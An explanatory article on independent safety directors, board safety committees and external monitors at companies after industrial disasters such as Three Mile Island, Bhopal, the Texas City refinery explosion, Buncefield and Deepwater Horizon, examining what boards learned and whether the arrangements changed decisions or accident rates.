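# Independent safety directors on corporate boards after industrial disasters

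## What a safety director is, and how to tell whether one makes a difference

A safety director is a board member who is not one of the company's managers and who has either expertise in the company's main hazard or particular responsibility for overseeing it. Many firms also give the title to the manager who runs the safety department, which is a different job. Since the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, investigators, regulators, legislators and large shareholders have often responded to industrial disasters by asking for such directors, a board safety committee, or an outside expert who checks the company's work and reports to the board. BP, the coal company Massey Energy, the New Zealand mine owner Pike River Coal, the Californian utility PG&E and Boeing all had or adopted such arrangements. Several AI developers also adopted or promised them between 2024 and 2026.

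The hope behind all of these is that the board will hear about a danger in time and make the company deal with it, but either step can fail.

### What a board sees

Shareholders elect a board of directors, often about a dozen people, to govern a company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, sets executives' pay and approves the largest investments, but it does not run plants. Some directors are also executives of the company. A non-executive director holds no other job there, comes in for meetings, and usually has another career or has retired from one. Non-executives can vote and ask questions, but they have limited time, do not give orders to staff, and know the sites less well than managers do.

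Union Carbide's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (1995) gives a fair picture of the job at a large chemical company. Eight of the eleven nominees were not employees. The board met eleven times in 1994, and its health, safety and environment committee met four times. Outside meetings, directors conferred with officers and spent time "reviewing material submitted by management".

Directors rarely have staff of their own, so managers decide which incidents go into the board papers, which measure to chart, and whether to show each site or an average of them all. Bad news can be lost this way even if nobody hides it. The US Department of Energy (2007), summarizing an independent review of BP's American refineries, described a reporting system that combined data on individual refineries into larger totals as it moved up the company, so the figures for each refinery were lost. A director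 who saw only the totals could not have told which refinery was in trouble.

Risks that start with executives are even harder to report. A safety engineer needs more nerve to report that a corroded pipe wasn't replaced because the chief executive cut the budget than to report the corrosion alone. *Roads to Ruin The Analysis*, a study of corporate crises, uses the term risk "glass ceilings" for the inability of risk managers and internal auditors to report on risks that originate above them in the hierarchy. One remedy in *Roads to Ruin* (2011) is to change the status of risk staff so that they can safely discuss what they find at every level, including the board.

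### Process safety and personal safety

Even an honest and complete report can mislead if it uses the wrong measure. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. Personal safety, which companies usually measure by injury rates, means preventing injuries to individual workers from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents.

Suppose a refinery runs a campaign on gloves, handrails and careful driving, and its injuries fall from twelve a year to four. Over the same years, its understaffed maintenance department keeps postponing tests of the relief valves, which release pressure before a vessel bursts. A valve that has rusted shut may hurt nobody until the pressure rises too high, but the vessel could then burst and kill more people than the campaign saved from injury. A board that receives only the injury rate will believe the plant is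 getting safer when it is getting more dangerous.

The example is invented, but BP made the same error. Admiral Frank Bowman, a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, sat on the panel that reviewed BP's refineries after the 2005 Texas City explosion. In *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*, Bowman (2007) told a committee of Congress that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. He also quoted the panel's warning that time without an accident may only breed complacency.

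The usual remedy is to give the board other numbers. Leading indicators measure how well safeguards are working before an accident, such as the share of relief-valve tests that are overdue. Lagging indicators count accidents and releases that have already happened. API RP 754, the refining industry's reporting standard, calls the most serious class of these releases "Tier 1 process safety events." A large company may have enough Tier 1 events to show a trend, while explosions that kill many people are almost always too rare to show one.

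### Four arrangements

Companies and lawmakers have tried four ways of making a board better at this.

A *director with hazard expertise* adds knowledge. How much the role requires was already in dispute when the Los Angeles Times' *Greening of the Boardroom* (1989) asked what environmentalists could do as directors. Alice Rivlin, an economist on Union Carbide's board, thought outside directors were mainly there to ask managers good questions, such as whether the company was ready for an accident, and then "How do you know?" Carl Pope of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, answered in effect that anyone can ask, but an outsider who doesn't know where the pitfalls are may doubt management's figures and be unable to test them. Pope's argument is stronger, at least for technical hazards, because a director has to be able to judge the reply. Expertise in environmental policy, however, doesn't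 necessarily include technical hazards. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, sat on the board of the chemical maker Monsanto, whose chief executive valued him for translating public sentiment into advice. That is useful to a company, but it has little to do with judging whether a plant's equipment is safe.

A *board safety committee*, a group of directors assigned to oversee safety, has more time for the subject than a full board, which must also deal with accounts, acquisitions and succession. A committee can spend an afternoon on one refinery. However, its members don't have to know anything about the hazard, and if the committee has no expert and no information source of its own, the extra time only gives it longer to read management's papers.

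An *independent monitor* is an outside expert who checks the company's safety work and reports to the board, giving directors information that has not first passed through the managers responsible. Monitors are not directors and have no vote. They depend on the board to act, and on the terms of their appointment for access to sites and documents.

A *legal duty on every director* adds personal liability. Directors who may be held liable for a failure have a reason to insist on hearing bad news, and they cannot leave safety to a colleague who knows about it. However, a director can try to meet the duty with paperwork alone.

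Shareholders can also sue, alleging that directors in bad faith either failed to set up a system for monitoring a central risk or ignored the one they had. This is an oversight claim, which Delaware lawyers call a Caremark claim. Poor judgment, or a monitoring system that turned out to be inadequate, is not enough to show bad faith.

### Three questions

The same three questions apply to every case. Did the board learn things it had not known? Did it change decisions on money, shutdowns or personnel? Did serious accidents become rarer?

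Evidence on what a board learned comes from minutes, testimony and monitors' reports, but companies seldom publish minutes unless a court or an inquiry makes them. Decisions are easier to observe, such as closing a unit that managers wanted to keep running, raising a maintenance budget, withholding a bonus or removing an executive. But it is hard to attribute these decisions to the appointment of a safety director, because disasters change decisions by themselves. *A Dynamic Model of Organizational Decision Making* follows a multinational chemical firm, which it calls Chemco, over the six years after the Bhopal gas leak. Chemco disposed of one plant and sold a business, and the study attributes both decisions in large part to a disaster at another company. If Chemco had also appointed a safety director in those years, observers might well have credited the director with those decisions.

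Accidents are what people care about most, but they are the hardest of the three measures to interpret. If a plant has a major accident once in thirty years on average, and the risk is constant from year to year, it has about a 72 percent chance of getting through any given decade without one. If a new committee halves the risk, that chance rises only to about 85 percent, so one company's record of major accidents over a decade is weak evidence of whether its committee works. Smaller releases are more informative because there are more of them. But after a disaster, a company has usually also changed its managers, spent money on repairs and drawn more inspectors, so a fall in accidents has several possible causes.

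Appointing a safety director does not show what information reaches that person, whether the other directors listen, or whether the plant changes. Russell Train, one of the best-known conservationists in the United States, had been a director of Union Carbide for seven years at the time of the Bhopal disaster in 1984. Having a respected name on the board evidently did not prevent the disaster, though Train was not a chemical engineer, and one case cannot show that such directors are useless.

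### Three early precedents

**GPU Nuclear.** After one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the undamaged one, TMI-1, to stay shut. The owner, General Public Utilities, then had to persuade the NRC that its management was fit to run TMI-1. But NRC staff found that someone had falsified leak tests at the damaged reactor, and that management's negligence was partly to blame. In November 1983 the parent company's chairman promised to rebuild the board of GPU Nuclear, the subsidiary that operated its reactors. The board would have an outside chairman and three other outside directors, according to a letter GPU Nuclear's president sent to the NRC (Clark, 1984). Those three would form a Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee with an independent staff, and its reports would go to the NRC and the public.

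*NRC Staff's Comments in Response to the Commission's Order* (Goldberg, 1984) set out the staff's position that TMI-1 could restart at about a quarter of full power, with NRC inspectors present around the clock at least until the promised committee and the company's quality checks were working. Going above a quarter depended on several conditions, including a functioning committee.

The committee began work in February 1984 and hired a staff of seven through a contractor. GPU Nuclear's *Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee Report No. 1* (1984) records no violations and judges safety attitudes satisfactory, but the committee objected that repairs to one containment valve had taken twenty days. It also pointed out that nobody could confirm the position of several waste valves that had to stay closed to keep the two reactors' systems separate, and recommended a physical barrier. The board's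 chairman told Clark to reply in time for the committee to assess his answer in its next report.

Ten years later the arrangement was still in place. Staff were based permanently at the plants, toured them off-shift, read logbooks and sat in on daily meetings. GPU Nuclear's *Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee Semiannual Report Number 20* (1994) criticizes the handling of a leaking valve at TMI-1. Plant personnel had not properly assessed possible damage to the studs when they first found the leak, and a failure while the reactor was at power could have caused a loss of coolant. The committee also noted that an action plan due in January was not issued until the end of March.

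This is strong evidence about what the board learned, better than most later cases offer. The evidence about decisions is weaker. The clearest reversal in the 1994 report was a decision to shut TMI-1 down instead of trying to reseat a leaking relief valve while the reactor ran, and it followed a question from the NRC. As for results, the committee concluded that overall safety had improved in 1993, but its members were directors of the company they were grading, and the NRC had meanwhile marked down TMI-1's operations for laxity in following procedures. The staff had also become less independent. By 1994 it consisted of one contractor and two GPU Nuclear employees at each site, and one employee had recently rotated from the Oyster Creek staff into the plant that staff monitored.

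**Union Carbide.** In December 1984 toxic methyl isocyanate gas escaped from the pesticide plant of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary at Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The next year the board created a Health, Safety and Environmental Affairs Committee, which took over work from its Public Policy Committee. Union Carbide said only that the committee reviewed policies, performance, compliance, and any significant problem along with management's response to it. It mentioned no separate staff. The committee's chairman in 1995 had a chemistry degree and had been president of the aluminum producer Alcoa. Other members included a retired life-insurance executive, a former ambassador and William Sneath, who had been Union Carbide's chief executive until two years before Bhopal.

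In August 1985, Union Carbide announced a $100 million safety and environmental program alongside job cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide to Eliminate 4,000 Jobs in Restructuring Plan* (1985). It is unknown whether the committee had any part in this. The later history of the hazard is also little help in judging the committee's effect. *Hazard Concerns* (Tyabji, 2012) notes that the sister plant in West Virginia kept storing methyl isocyanate until 2011 despite several accidents. But Union Carbide sold its pesticide business in 1986, so later owners were responsible for most of those years.

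**Exxon.** The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. New York City pension funds with six million Exxon shares threatened to vote against management at the annual meeting in May. Shortly before the meeting, the company promised to add a director with an environmental background, according to the Associated Press story *Exxon, at Shareholders' Urging, Vows New Environment Policies* in the Los Angeles Times. In August Exxon elected John Steele, an oceanographer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, and put him on a new public issues committee.

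The Los Angeles Times' *Exxon's Environmentalist Director Gets Mixed Review* reported that New York's comptroller, who had pressed for the change, praised Steele's appointment, while Friends of the Earth, which had helped nominate the former senator Gaylord Nelson, called it an outrage. Steele said that his job would be "to comment and to advise the board", and that he was no advocate. He studied the dynamics of marine ecosystems, which is relevant to the effects of spilled oil on the sea but hardly to how a company crews and navigates its tankers. He was one of fifteen directors. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon Turns Down Environmental Initiatives* reported that when shareholders later voted on the Valdez Principles, an environmental code for companies, Exxon's chairman recommended rejecting them because the company already had a policy of obeying environmental law. No public evidence ties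 a decision about ships, crews or spending to Steele's presence on the board. In 2017, again under shareholder pressure, the company elected another scientist from Woods Hole, its former president Susan Avery. Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Nod to Climate Change* reported that Exxon's harshest critics dismissed the move as an empty gesture.

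## What the inquiries after Texas City and Buncefield asked of boards

After an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people in March 2005, two inquiries criticized BP's board. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, asked the board to hire an independent monitor. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) asked BP's board to add a director who knew refineries. The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

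### The explosion

On the morning of March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit that had been down for maintenance. The unit made high-octane ingredients for gasoline and included a 170-foot distillation tower, which separated a hydrocarbon mixture into lighter and heavier parts. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the next few hours.

The startup instructions required operators to let liquid out of the tower as they pumped more in. Instead, an operator closed the outlet valve, and the crew pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without draining any. The level gauge was faulty and covered only the lowest part of the tower. At 1:04 p.m. the control screen showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm never went off.

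The liquid then spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the side of the tower to three relief valves. As the pipe filled, the pressure at the bottom roughly tripled, and the valves opened for six minutes. They emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases, with a 113-foot stack open to the air. A flare would have burned off the vapor safely, but neither Amoco nor BP had connected one. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated as it fell. At 1:20 p.m. the vapor cloud exploded. The most likely ignition source was a diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum.

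All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. The CSB counted 180 injured, and the Baker Panel reported more than 170. Officials told 43,000 people to stay indoors, and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

There had been plenty of warnings about this equipment. The same stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. The liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. On the day of the accident, the unit started up even though staff had already reported that the gauge was malfunctioning. The operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

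### What BP's executives and directors knew

In late 2004 BP's refining executives called for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005. Three people had died at Texas City in 2004, and studies that BP's senior managers had seen linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. The head of the refinery objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

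In January 2005 the Telos Group, a consulting firm, reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" at Texas City after surveying 1,080 employees and interviewing 112. In February the refinery's managers presented the main findings and a list of spending cuts to two of BP's vice presidents, and proposed restoring another $41 million the next year. On March 15, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan included a warning that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

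The executives therefore knew a good deal, but they were also watching the injury rate, which at Texas City was a third of the industry average. According to the CSB, BP's vice president for refining safety said that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but did not because injury rates had improved. A group vice president also raised the site's bonus scores. BP thus decided against further intervention because it confused personal safety with process safety.

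BP's board had a committee that oversaw safety, the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, and management sent it a report covering process safety every year from 1999 to 2005. But the CSB found that the safety reports to executives and directors did not mention the three major accidents at Texas City.

The CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said in a March 2007 speech that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information (Claims Journal, 2007). A board that never gets the warnings needs a better source of information, while one that gets them and does nothing needs members who understand them or have a stronger reason to act. The missing accidents suggest that the directors were poorly informed. Still, a committee that had been reading annual safety reports since 1999 could have asked for figures on each refinery.

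### The Baker Panel and its monitor

The Texas City refinery had two more serious incidents in the summer of 2005, one of them a large hydrogen fire. On August 17, before finishing its own investigation, the CSB (2005) issued an urgent recommendation that BP's board commission an independent panel to review how the company oversaw safety at its five North American refineries. The CSB also asked BP to give the panel money, company records and access to employees. BP accepted the same day and named the panel in October.

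Baker's ten colleagues included Admiral Bowman, several people with long careers in chemical or refinery engineering, a union official who monitored refinery safety, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of complex systems. BP paid for the work, but in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt accepted the report as thorough, independent and credible.

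The panel's job, unlike the CSB's, was to judge BP's safety culture and oversight at all five refineries. Under its charter, it was not to assign blame or duplicate the search for the causes of the explosion. The panel visited the sites, surveyed the workforce, interviewed staff and managers, and sent in technical consultants. In January 2007, *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concluded that all five refineries had material deficiencies in process safety.

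The two inquiries also differed about money. The CSB blamed cost-cutting outright. Baker and colleagues wrote that they lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, though they thought it had not always provided adequate resources. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported this as a finding of "no evidence" that BP had scrimped, which is more favorable to BP than what the panel wrote. If budget cuts helped cause the accident, as the CSB's evidence suggests, better accident statistics alone won't be enough, and directors also need to examine how a budget will affect safety before they approve it.

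The Baker panel found that BP's directors had monitored process safety but relied on what management presented to them. It also found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. The panel said it was measuring the board against best practice, not the law, so its findings do not mean that directors breached a legal duty.

Of the panel's ten recommendations, the ninth dealt with the board's monitoring. It had three parts:

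- The board should monitor both BP's progress on the panel's recommendations and the refineries' continuing process safety performance.
- For at least five calendar years, it should engage an independent monitor to report to it annually on that progress.
- It should report publicly on the progress and on process safety performance.

This is a remedy for a board that does not get the warnings. Publication also lets outsiders see whether BP is keeping its promises. The five-year term addressed another of the panel's worries, that BP would lose interest once refining profits fell or its managers changed. BP had already failed to apply the lessons of the 2000 accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland.

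However, the monitor tracked only progress on the panel's recommendations at five American refineries. This left out the rest of BP, including the offshore drilling that led to its next disaster. The monitor also reported only once a year, whereas GPU Nuclear's safety committee had staff at the reactors every day.

None of the ten recommendations to BP explicitly includes appointing a new director. The third, on knowledge and expertise, covers executives, refining managers, workers and contractors. The first, however, puts the board at the head of those who must lead on process safety and match their words with their actions.

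### The CSB's request for a director

The CSB published its own report two months later, on March 20, 2007. It said that one root cause of the explosion was the board's failure to effectively oversee BP's safety culture and its work on preventing major accidents. Two of the CSB's three new recommendations to the board were to make sure that executives set up an incident reporting system that staff could use without fear of retaliation, and that they used leading and lagging indicators of process safety.

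In recommendation R11, the CSB asked BP to appoint an additional non-executive director with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety" and put them on the board's safety committee. The CSB explained that no member of BP's board had a background in either field, and none had designated responsibility for leading on health and safety. R11 addressed the lack of expertise directly but the lack of responsibility less clearly, since it gave the new director a committee seat without an individual duty to check BP's defenses against major accidents.

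The idea came partly from Britain. The CSB cited 2002 guidance from the UK Health and Safety Commission, which recommended that every board name one of its members "health and safety director". It also cited a report on the Grangemouth accidents in which the British regulator reminded directors that they were responsible for controlling major hazards. A regulator had therefore told BP about its directors' role in preventing major accidents well before Texas City.

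A director who had run a refinery would probably have distrusted the low injury rate in 2004 and asked about overdue inspections and fires at each site. This applies Carl Pope's argument for expert directors to refineries. But the director would still have depended on management for the answers, and the committee's papers left out the accidents that mattered most. R11 seems strongest when combined with a monitor like the Baker Panel's, because the new director could judge the monitor's findings and use a board vote to act on them.

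### How the CSB closed its request

The CSB closed R11 on May 25, 2016, after more than nine years, with the status "Acceptable Alternative Action". This means that BP had not followed R11 exactly but had done something the CSB thought served the same purpose. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* lists three measures. BP's safety committee, which had become the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee (SEEAC) in 2006, had a process for regularly reviewing process safety with senior management, including a range of leading and lagging indicators. The board had added several directors with backgrounds relevant to overseeing process safety in refining and BP's other businesses. An independent expert in refinery process safety was also advising the SEEAC on the refining division's progress.

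The CSB had asked for a director but accepted a substitute that included an arrangement much like the Baker Panel's monitor. An adviser with current knowledge of refineries may learn more about their condition than a director who visits occasionally. But an adviser has no vote, and the board can let the appointment lapse.

The closure is also weaker evidence of compliance than its title suggests. The CSB reviewed measures that BP had submitted and concluded only that the purpose of R11 "appears" to have been met. It did not name the new directors, say when they joined, or say whether any of them had worked in a refinery. "Backgrounds and expertise related to" oversight is a looser test than professional experience of refinery operations, and a director from a different hazardous industry could pass it. The decision shows that BP changed its board and its committee's routine to the CSB's satisfaction,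 but it gives no accident figures and no example of a warning that the new arrangements brought to light or a decision that they changed.

R11 was one of 26 recommendations from the Texas City investigation. In a later digest of the case, the CSB counted 25 of them as successfully closed, and the one still open was addressed to the federal workplace safety regulator. Judging by R11, though, "successfully closed" can mean that the CSB accepted something other than what it had asked for.

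### A common set of numbers

Another of the 26 recommendations probably affected more companies than R11 did. The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a national standard of process safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants. The standard was to include leading and lagging indicators, some for individual plants and some for nationwide public reporting. The Baker Panel had likewise asked BP to help develop a common set of indicators with the CSB, the industry and labor. The result was API RP 754, which defines Tier 1 process safety events.

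A shared definition lets directors who are not engineers compare one refinery with another, or their company with a competitor, and makes it harder for managers to redefine a bad year as a good one. At Texas City, three of the eight earlier releases from the blowdown stack were in no BP database, and staff had recorded the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. Some may have been too small to count as Tier 1 events, but a common rule would at least have given staff a test to apply.

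Even so, a standard can't make people report incidents. The refinery's 2005 safety plan noted that the site was not reporting every incident, because people feared the consequences. The CSB's request for reporting without retaliation therefore mattered as much as its request for indicators. If staff hide small releases, the board gets a reassuring Tier 1 count and may mistake the worst-run plant for the safest.

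### Buncefield and the British principles

In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* (2007), the press release for the CSB's report, Merritt said she hoped that the two Texas City reports would set "a new standard of care" for boards and chief executives. A second accident was already creating similar pressure in Britain. On December 11, 2005, explosions and fire wrecked the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England, injuring 43 people and spreading smoke across the region. The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) puts the cost at more than 1.25 billion euros, which made Buncefield the most expensive industrial disaster in British history.

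Industry and regulators responded jointly. A task group, BSTG, produced a first set of standards, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, and then handed over to a standing body that became known as the Process Safety Leadership Group. That group's final report, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), came out on the fourth anniversary of the fire. The group also issued a short statement of principles for company leaders. Its signatories included four trade associations, the safety and environmental regulators, and a union adviser on behalf of the Trades Union Congress.

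The Process Safety Leadership Group's *PSLG Principles of Process Safety Leadership* (2009) states that at least one board member "should be fully conversant in process safety management". That member is to advise the board on how well the company is managing its process safety risks and on how the board's own decisions will affect process safety. The second duty, which R11 does not spell out, closely fits the Texas City case. A director with that duty would have had to tell the board, even unasked, what a 25 percent cut might do to an old refinery.

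In other ways the British request is easier to meet. The board member conversant in process safety can be an executive, so a company could name its own head of operations, who may be responsible for the problems the board needs to hear about. The principles do not require this member to have experience of running a hazardous plant. Where a company's board sits outside Britain, responsibility for showing leadership passes to its most senior British managers, which exempts the boards of many multinationals.

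The signatories committed to work toward the principles but accepted that companies might differ in the details and timing. UKOPA (2025), the pipeline operators' association and one of the signatories, has a version that replaces "should" with "shall". The fuel storage report carried more force because regulators expected fuel sites to adopt its recommendations where appropriate and practicable, as Ramsden (2010) noted in *Buncefield Process Safety Report*. It is much harder for an inspector to check whether a director is "fully conversant" with a subject than whether a storage tank has the recommended equipment.

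The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, spread the idea abroad with guidance it issued in 2012. An expert group of companies, trade bodies and regulators produced the guidance. One member, Chris Hunt, had signed the British principles on behalf of the UK Petroleum Industry Association. The guidance includes a questionnaire for chief executives and directors to answer themselves, with yes, no or uncertain, before they consult their safety manager. One question is whether the company has a designated board member responsible for process safety. Others cover two problems that existed at Texas City, bonus schemes that reward production at the expense of safety and leaders who cut budgets without considering the age and condition of each plant.

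The OECD guidance is voluntary, and a company that scores itself badly does not have to tell anyone. Its standard for expertise is also lower than the CSB's, since the designated director only has to be responsible for process safety and does not have to have worked in it.

### Whether one expert lets the others off

If a board has only one safety expert, the other directors may stop asking about safety because they assume their colleague has it covered, leaving nobody to catch what the expert misses. The expert may also have picked up the industry's blind spots over a long career. A former refinery manager praised for thirty years for low injury rates, for example, could make the same mistake as BP.

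The inquiries mostly wanted the whole board to be accountable for process safety, not only a director with safety expertise. The Baker Panel addressed its demand for leadership to the whole board, as did the CSB with its requests on reporting and indicators. The Process Safety Leadership Group, in separate principles, asked for a board member conversant with process safety and for all board members to be held accountable for it. The OECD said most directly that leaders may delegate process safety tasks but keep the responsibility and accountability. New Zealand later wrote a similar idea into law, with a duty on every director.

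Holding the other directors accountable for safety gives them a reason to ask the expert questions, but it does not help them judge the answers. A retired banker who knows she will share the blame for an explosion still can't tell whether the expert is right about a corroded pipe, and relying on the expert may be the most sensible thing she can do.

Before Texas City, BP's board had no expert in refining or process safety, and its directors relied on management instead. Relying on an expert colleague who doesn't report to the chief executive is better, unless it makes the other directors much less curious. None of the inquiries offered evidence on how often this happens. The best protection is probably a second source of advice, such as an independent monitor who also reports to the whole board. The other directors can then notice when the monitor and the expert disagree, even if they could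 not have found the problem themselves.

More recent British guidance is meant to raise the knowledge of the whole board. The Institute of Directors' *Standard*, written with people from the petrochemical, nuclear, rail and other hazardous industries, describes what everyone who attends board meetings should know about managing the risk of a major accident. The CSB also later wrote guidance on preventing major accidents for the boards and executives of offshore oil and gas companies. Training of this kind could teach a director with a background in banking to ask why a safety chart shows injuries and not leaks, though it won't give her the expertise of a process engineer.

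## BP's board and BP's safety record since 2007

BP agreed to carry out all ten of the Baker Panel's recommendations, and in May 2007 its board appointed the independent monitor the panel had asked for. The board also began to receive process safety figures every quarter. But in October 2009 federal inspectors reported hundreds of violations at Texas City, which the monitor covered. His role did not extend to offshore drilling, and in April 2010 a blowout at an offshore well killed 11 people.

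### The monitor

The monitor, L. Duane Wilson, had sat on the Baker Panel. He knew refining well and did not owe his career to BP's executives. A chemical engineer, he joined the oil company Conoco in 1962, managed process engineering for seven years and later ran its research and engineering. He retired as a vice president of its merged successor, ConocoPhillips, at the end of 2002.

According to BP (2007), his remit was the one the panel had proposed and covered only the five American refineries. He reported to the chairman of the SEEAC, so his findings did not have to pass through refinery managers or the chief executive. The committee would then publish a report based on his assessment.

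Because Wilson had helped write the recommendations, he knew what the panel meant by them and had already studied BP's refineries. But he was also checking BP against his own panel's recommendations, which made him less likely to notice a danger the panel had missed.

The list left out most of BP's operations, and these were not part of Wilson's job. BP's *Form 20-F* for 2009, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, shows that the company also owned or had a share in seven European refineries, explored for or produced oil and gas in 30 countries, and was the largest producer in North America.

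### What the safety committee received

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes Wilson's appointment as one of four steps BP took instead of adding the refinery expert the CSB wanted on the board. BP also gave the SEEAC a larger role in assessing safety risks and set up a high-level internal committee on operational risk. The fourth step was a quarterly report called the Orange Book, which went to senior executives and the board.

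The Orange Book improved on the safety reports that BP's directors received before the Texas City explosion. Those reports had left out three major accidents at the refinery. A director who gets the same measures every quarter is more likely to notice when something is missing or getting worse.

For drilling, however, the CSB found the Orange Book a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. It covered exploration and production worldwide, so directors were unlikely to learn from it about trouble at a single well. BP had set no targets to judge the figures against, and they did not show whether the equipment and procedures that prevent a blowout were working. The CSB's examples of better measures include the number of overdue inspections, how often oil or gas enters a well unexpectedly (a "kick"), and how long crews take to respond.

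A director who had worked on drilling rigs might have asked for those numbers. The CSB argued that SEEAC members without such experience could end up "wholly reliant on an employee of the company" to tell them what their papers lacked. The same problem existed before 2005, though directors received fewer documents then.

The CSB cited the British utility Scottish Power as an example of a better system. The company held monthly meetings to review process safety figures at every level, from the individual plant to the board.

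### The 2009 penalty at Texas City

Texas City also had outside oversight besides Wilson's. In September 2005, BP had signed a settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. BP paid $21 million and agreed to hire an independent auditor, carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations, and determine whether individual pieces of equipment had adequate pressure relief. It had until September 22, 2009, to finish.

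OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* lists four fatal accidents at the refinery between July 2006 and October 2008, three of them after Wilson started work. One contractor died of an electric shock while working on a light, and a front-end loader struck and pinned another. The third was a process safety accident in January 2008. The top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed a BP employee, and OSHA cited the company for four serious violations.

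According to a July 2008 report commissioned by victims of the 2005 explosion, the refinery still had the same widespread violations (Claims Journal, *Texas Refinery Violations Could Lead to Another Major Accident*, 2008). The victims were trying to stop a plea deal under which BP would pay a $50 million fine, so they had a reason to make the refinery look bad. But OSHA's inspectors, who spent six months there in 2009, came to a similar conclusion.

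On October 30, 2009, OSHA proposed penalties of $87.43 million, the largest in its history. The U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labors OSHA issues record-breaking fines to BP* explains how the agency arrived at this figure:

- OSHA issued 270 notices for hazards that BP had not corrected as the 2005 settlement required. It charged $7,000 a day for 30 days on each, or $56.7 million in all.
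- OSHA also cited 439 new violations as willful, for another $30.7 million. Willful means that an employer knew of a violation and either intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to its workers' safety. Many of these violations involved pressure relief, the system that had released the liquid and vapor in 2005.

BP contested the findings. The refinery's manager, Keith Casey, called its efforts "among the most strenuous and comprehensive that the refining industry has ever seen", according to Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine* (2009).

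BP was partly right. Labor Department lawyers found that OSHA had duplicated 29 of the notices through a clerical error, and they cut that part of the penalty to $50.6 million. BP agreed in August 2010 to pay all of it. In July 2012 BP settled 409 of the 439 willful citations for $13 million. The U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* reports that OSHA withdrew 110 of them because BP had produced documents showing that the equipment met good practice, was out of service or fell outside the rules. OSHA also acknowledged that BP had made improvements before the 2009 inspection. The CSB's later verdict that "little changed" in BP's management of Texas City is therefore too harsh. But even without the duplicates and the withdrawn citations, hundreds of violations remained more than four years after the explosion.

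BP had problems at another refinery besides Texas City. In March 2010, Claims Journal reported that OSHA had proposed millions of dollars in penalties for willful violations at one of BP's refineries in the Midwest. BP had two refineries there, and Wilson monitored both.

All this counts against the monitoring arrangement, although Wilson and OSHA measured different things. Wilson followed progress on the panel's ten recommendations, while OSHA checked particular valves and instruments against the law and a signed agreement. A refinery can make good progress on leadership and training and still have relief valves that are too small. Either Wilson warned the SEEAC about these hazards and the directors did not get them fixed in time, or an annual review missed what inspectors found on site. In both cases, the directors could have asked early in 2009, without any technical expertise, whether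 the refinery would meet its September deadline.

The 2010 settlement gave outside experts a stronger position than Wilson, who had to rely on the board, because they were backed by a regulator that could impose fines. They checked BP's evaluations of its relief systems and automatic safety controls, OSHA received quarterly progress reports, and BP had to allocate $500 million to safety at the refinery. By July 2012 BP had corrected the violations covered by that year's settlement or had agreed to correct them by the end of the year. These results are hard to compare with those of Wilson's monitoring, because BP had also just paid a record penalty and some of the work was already under way.

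### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean, were preparing to temporarily leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. They were replacing the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater, which is lighter and so holds back oil and gas less firmly. Thick fluid had probably plugged one of the lines the crew used for a pressure test. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also found signs of confirmation bias in how the crew interpreted the pressures.

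Oil and gas rose up the well, reached the rig and ignited. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17. The rig sank, and the well released about 4 million barrels of oil, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017).

BP's directors took no part in that day's decisions, and a monitor who reported once a year would not have been present. The CSB criticized the board over how BP had run its drilling business for the previous two years.

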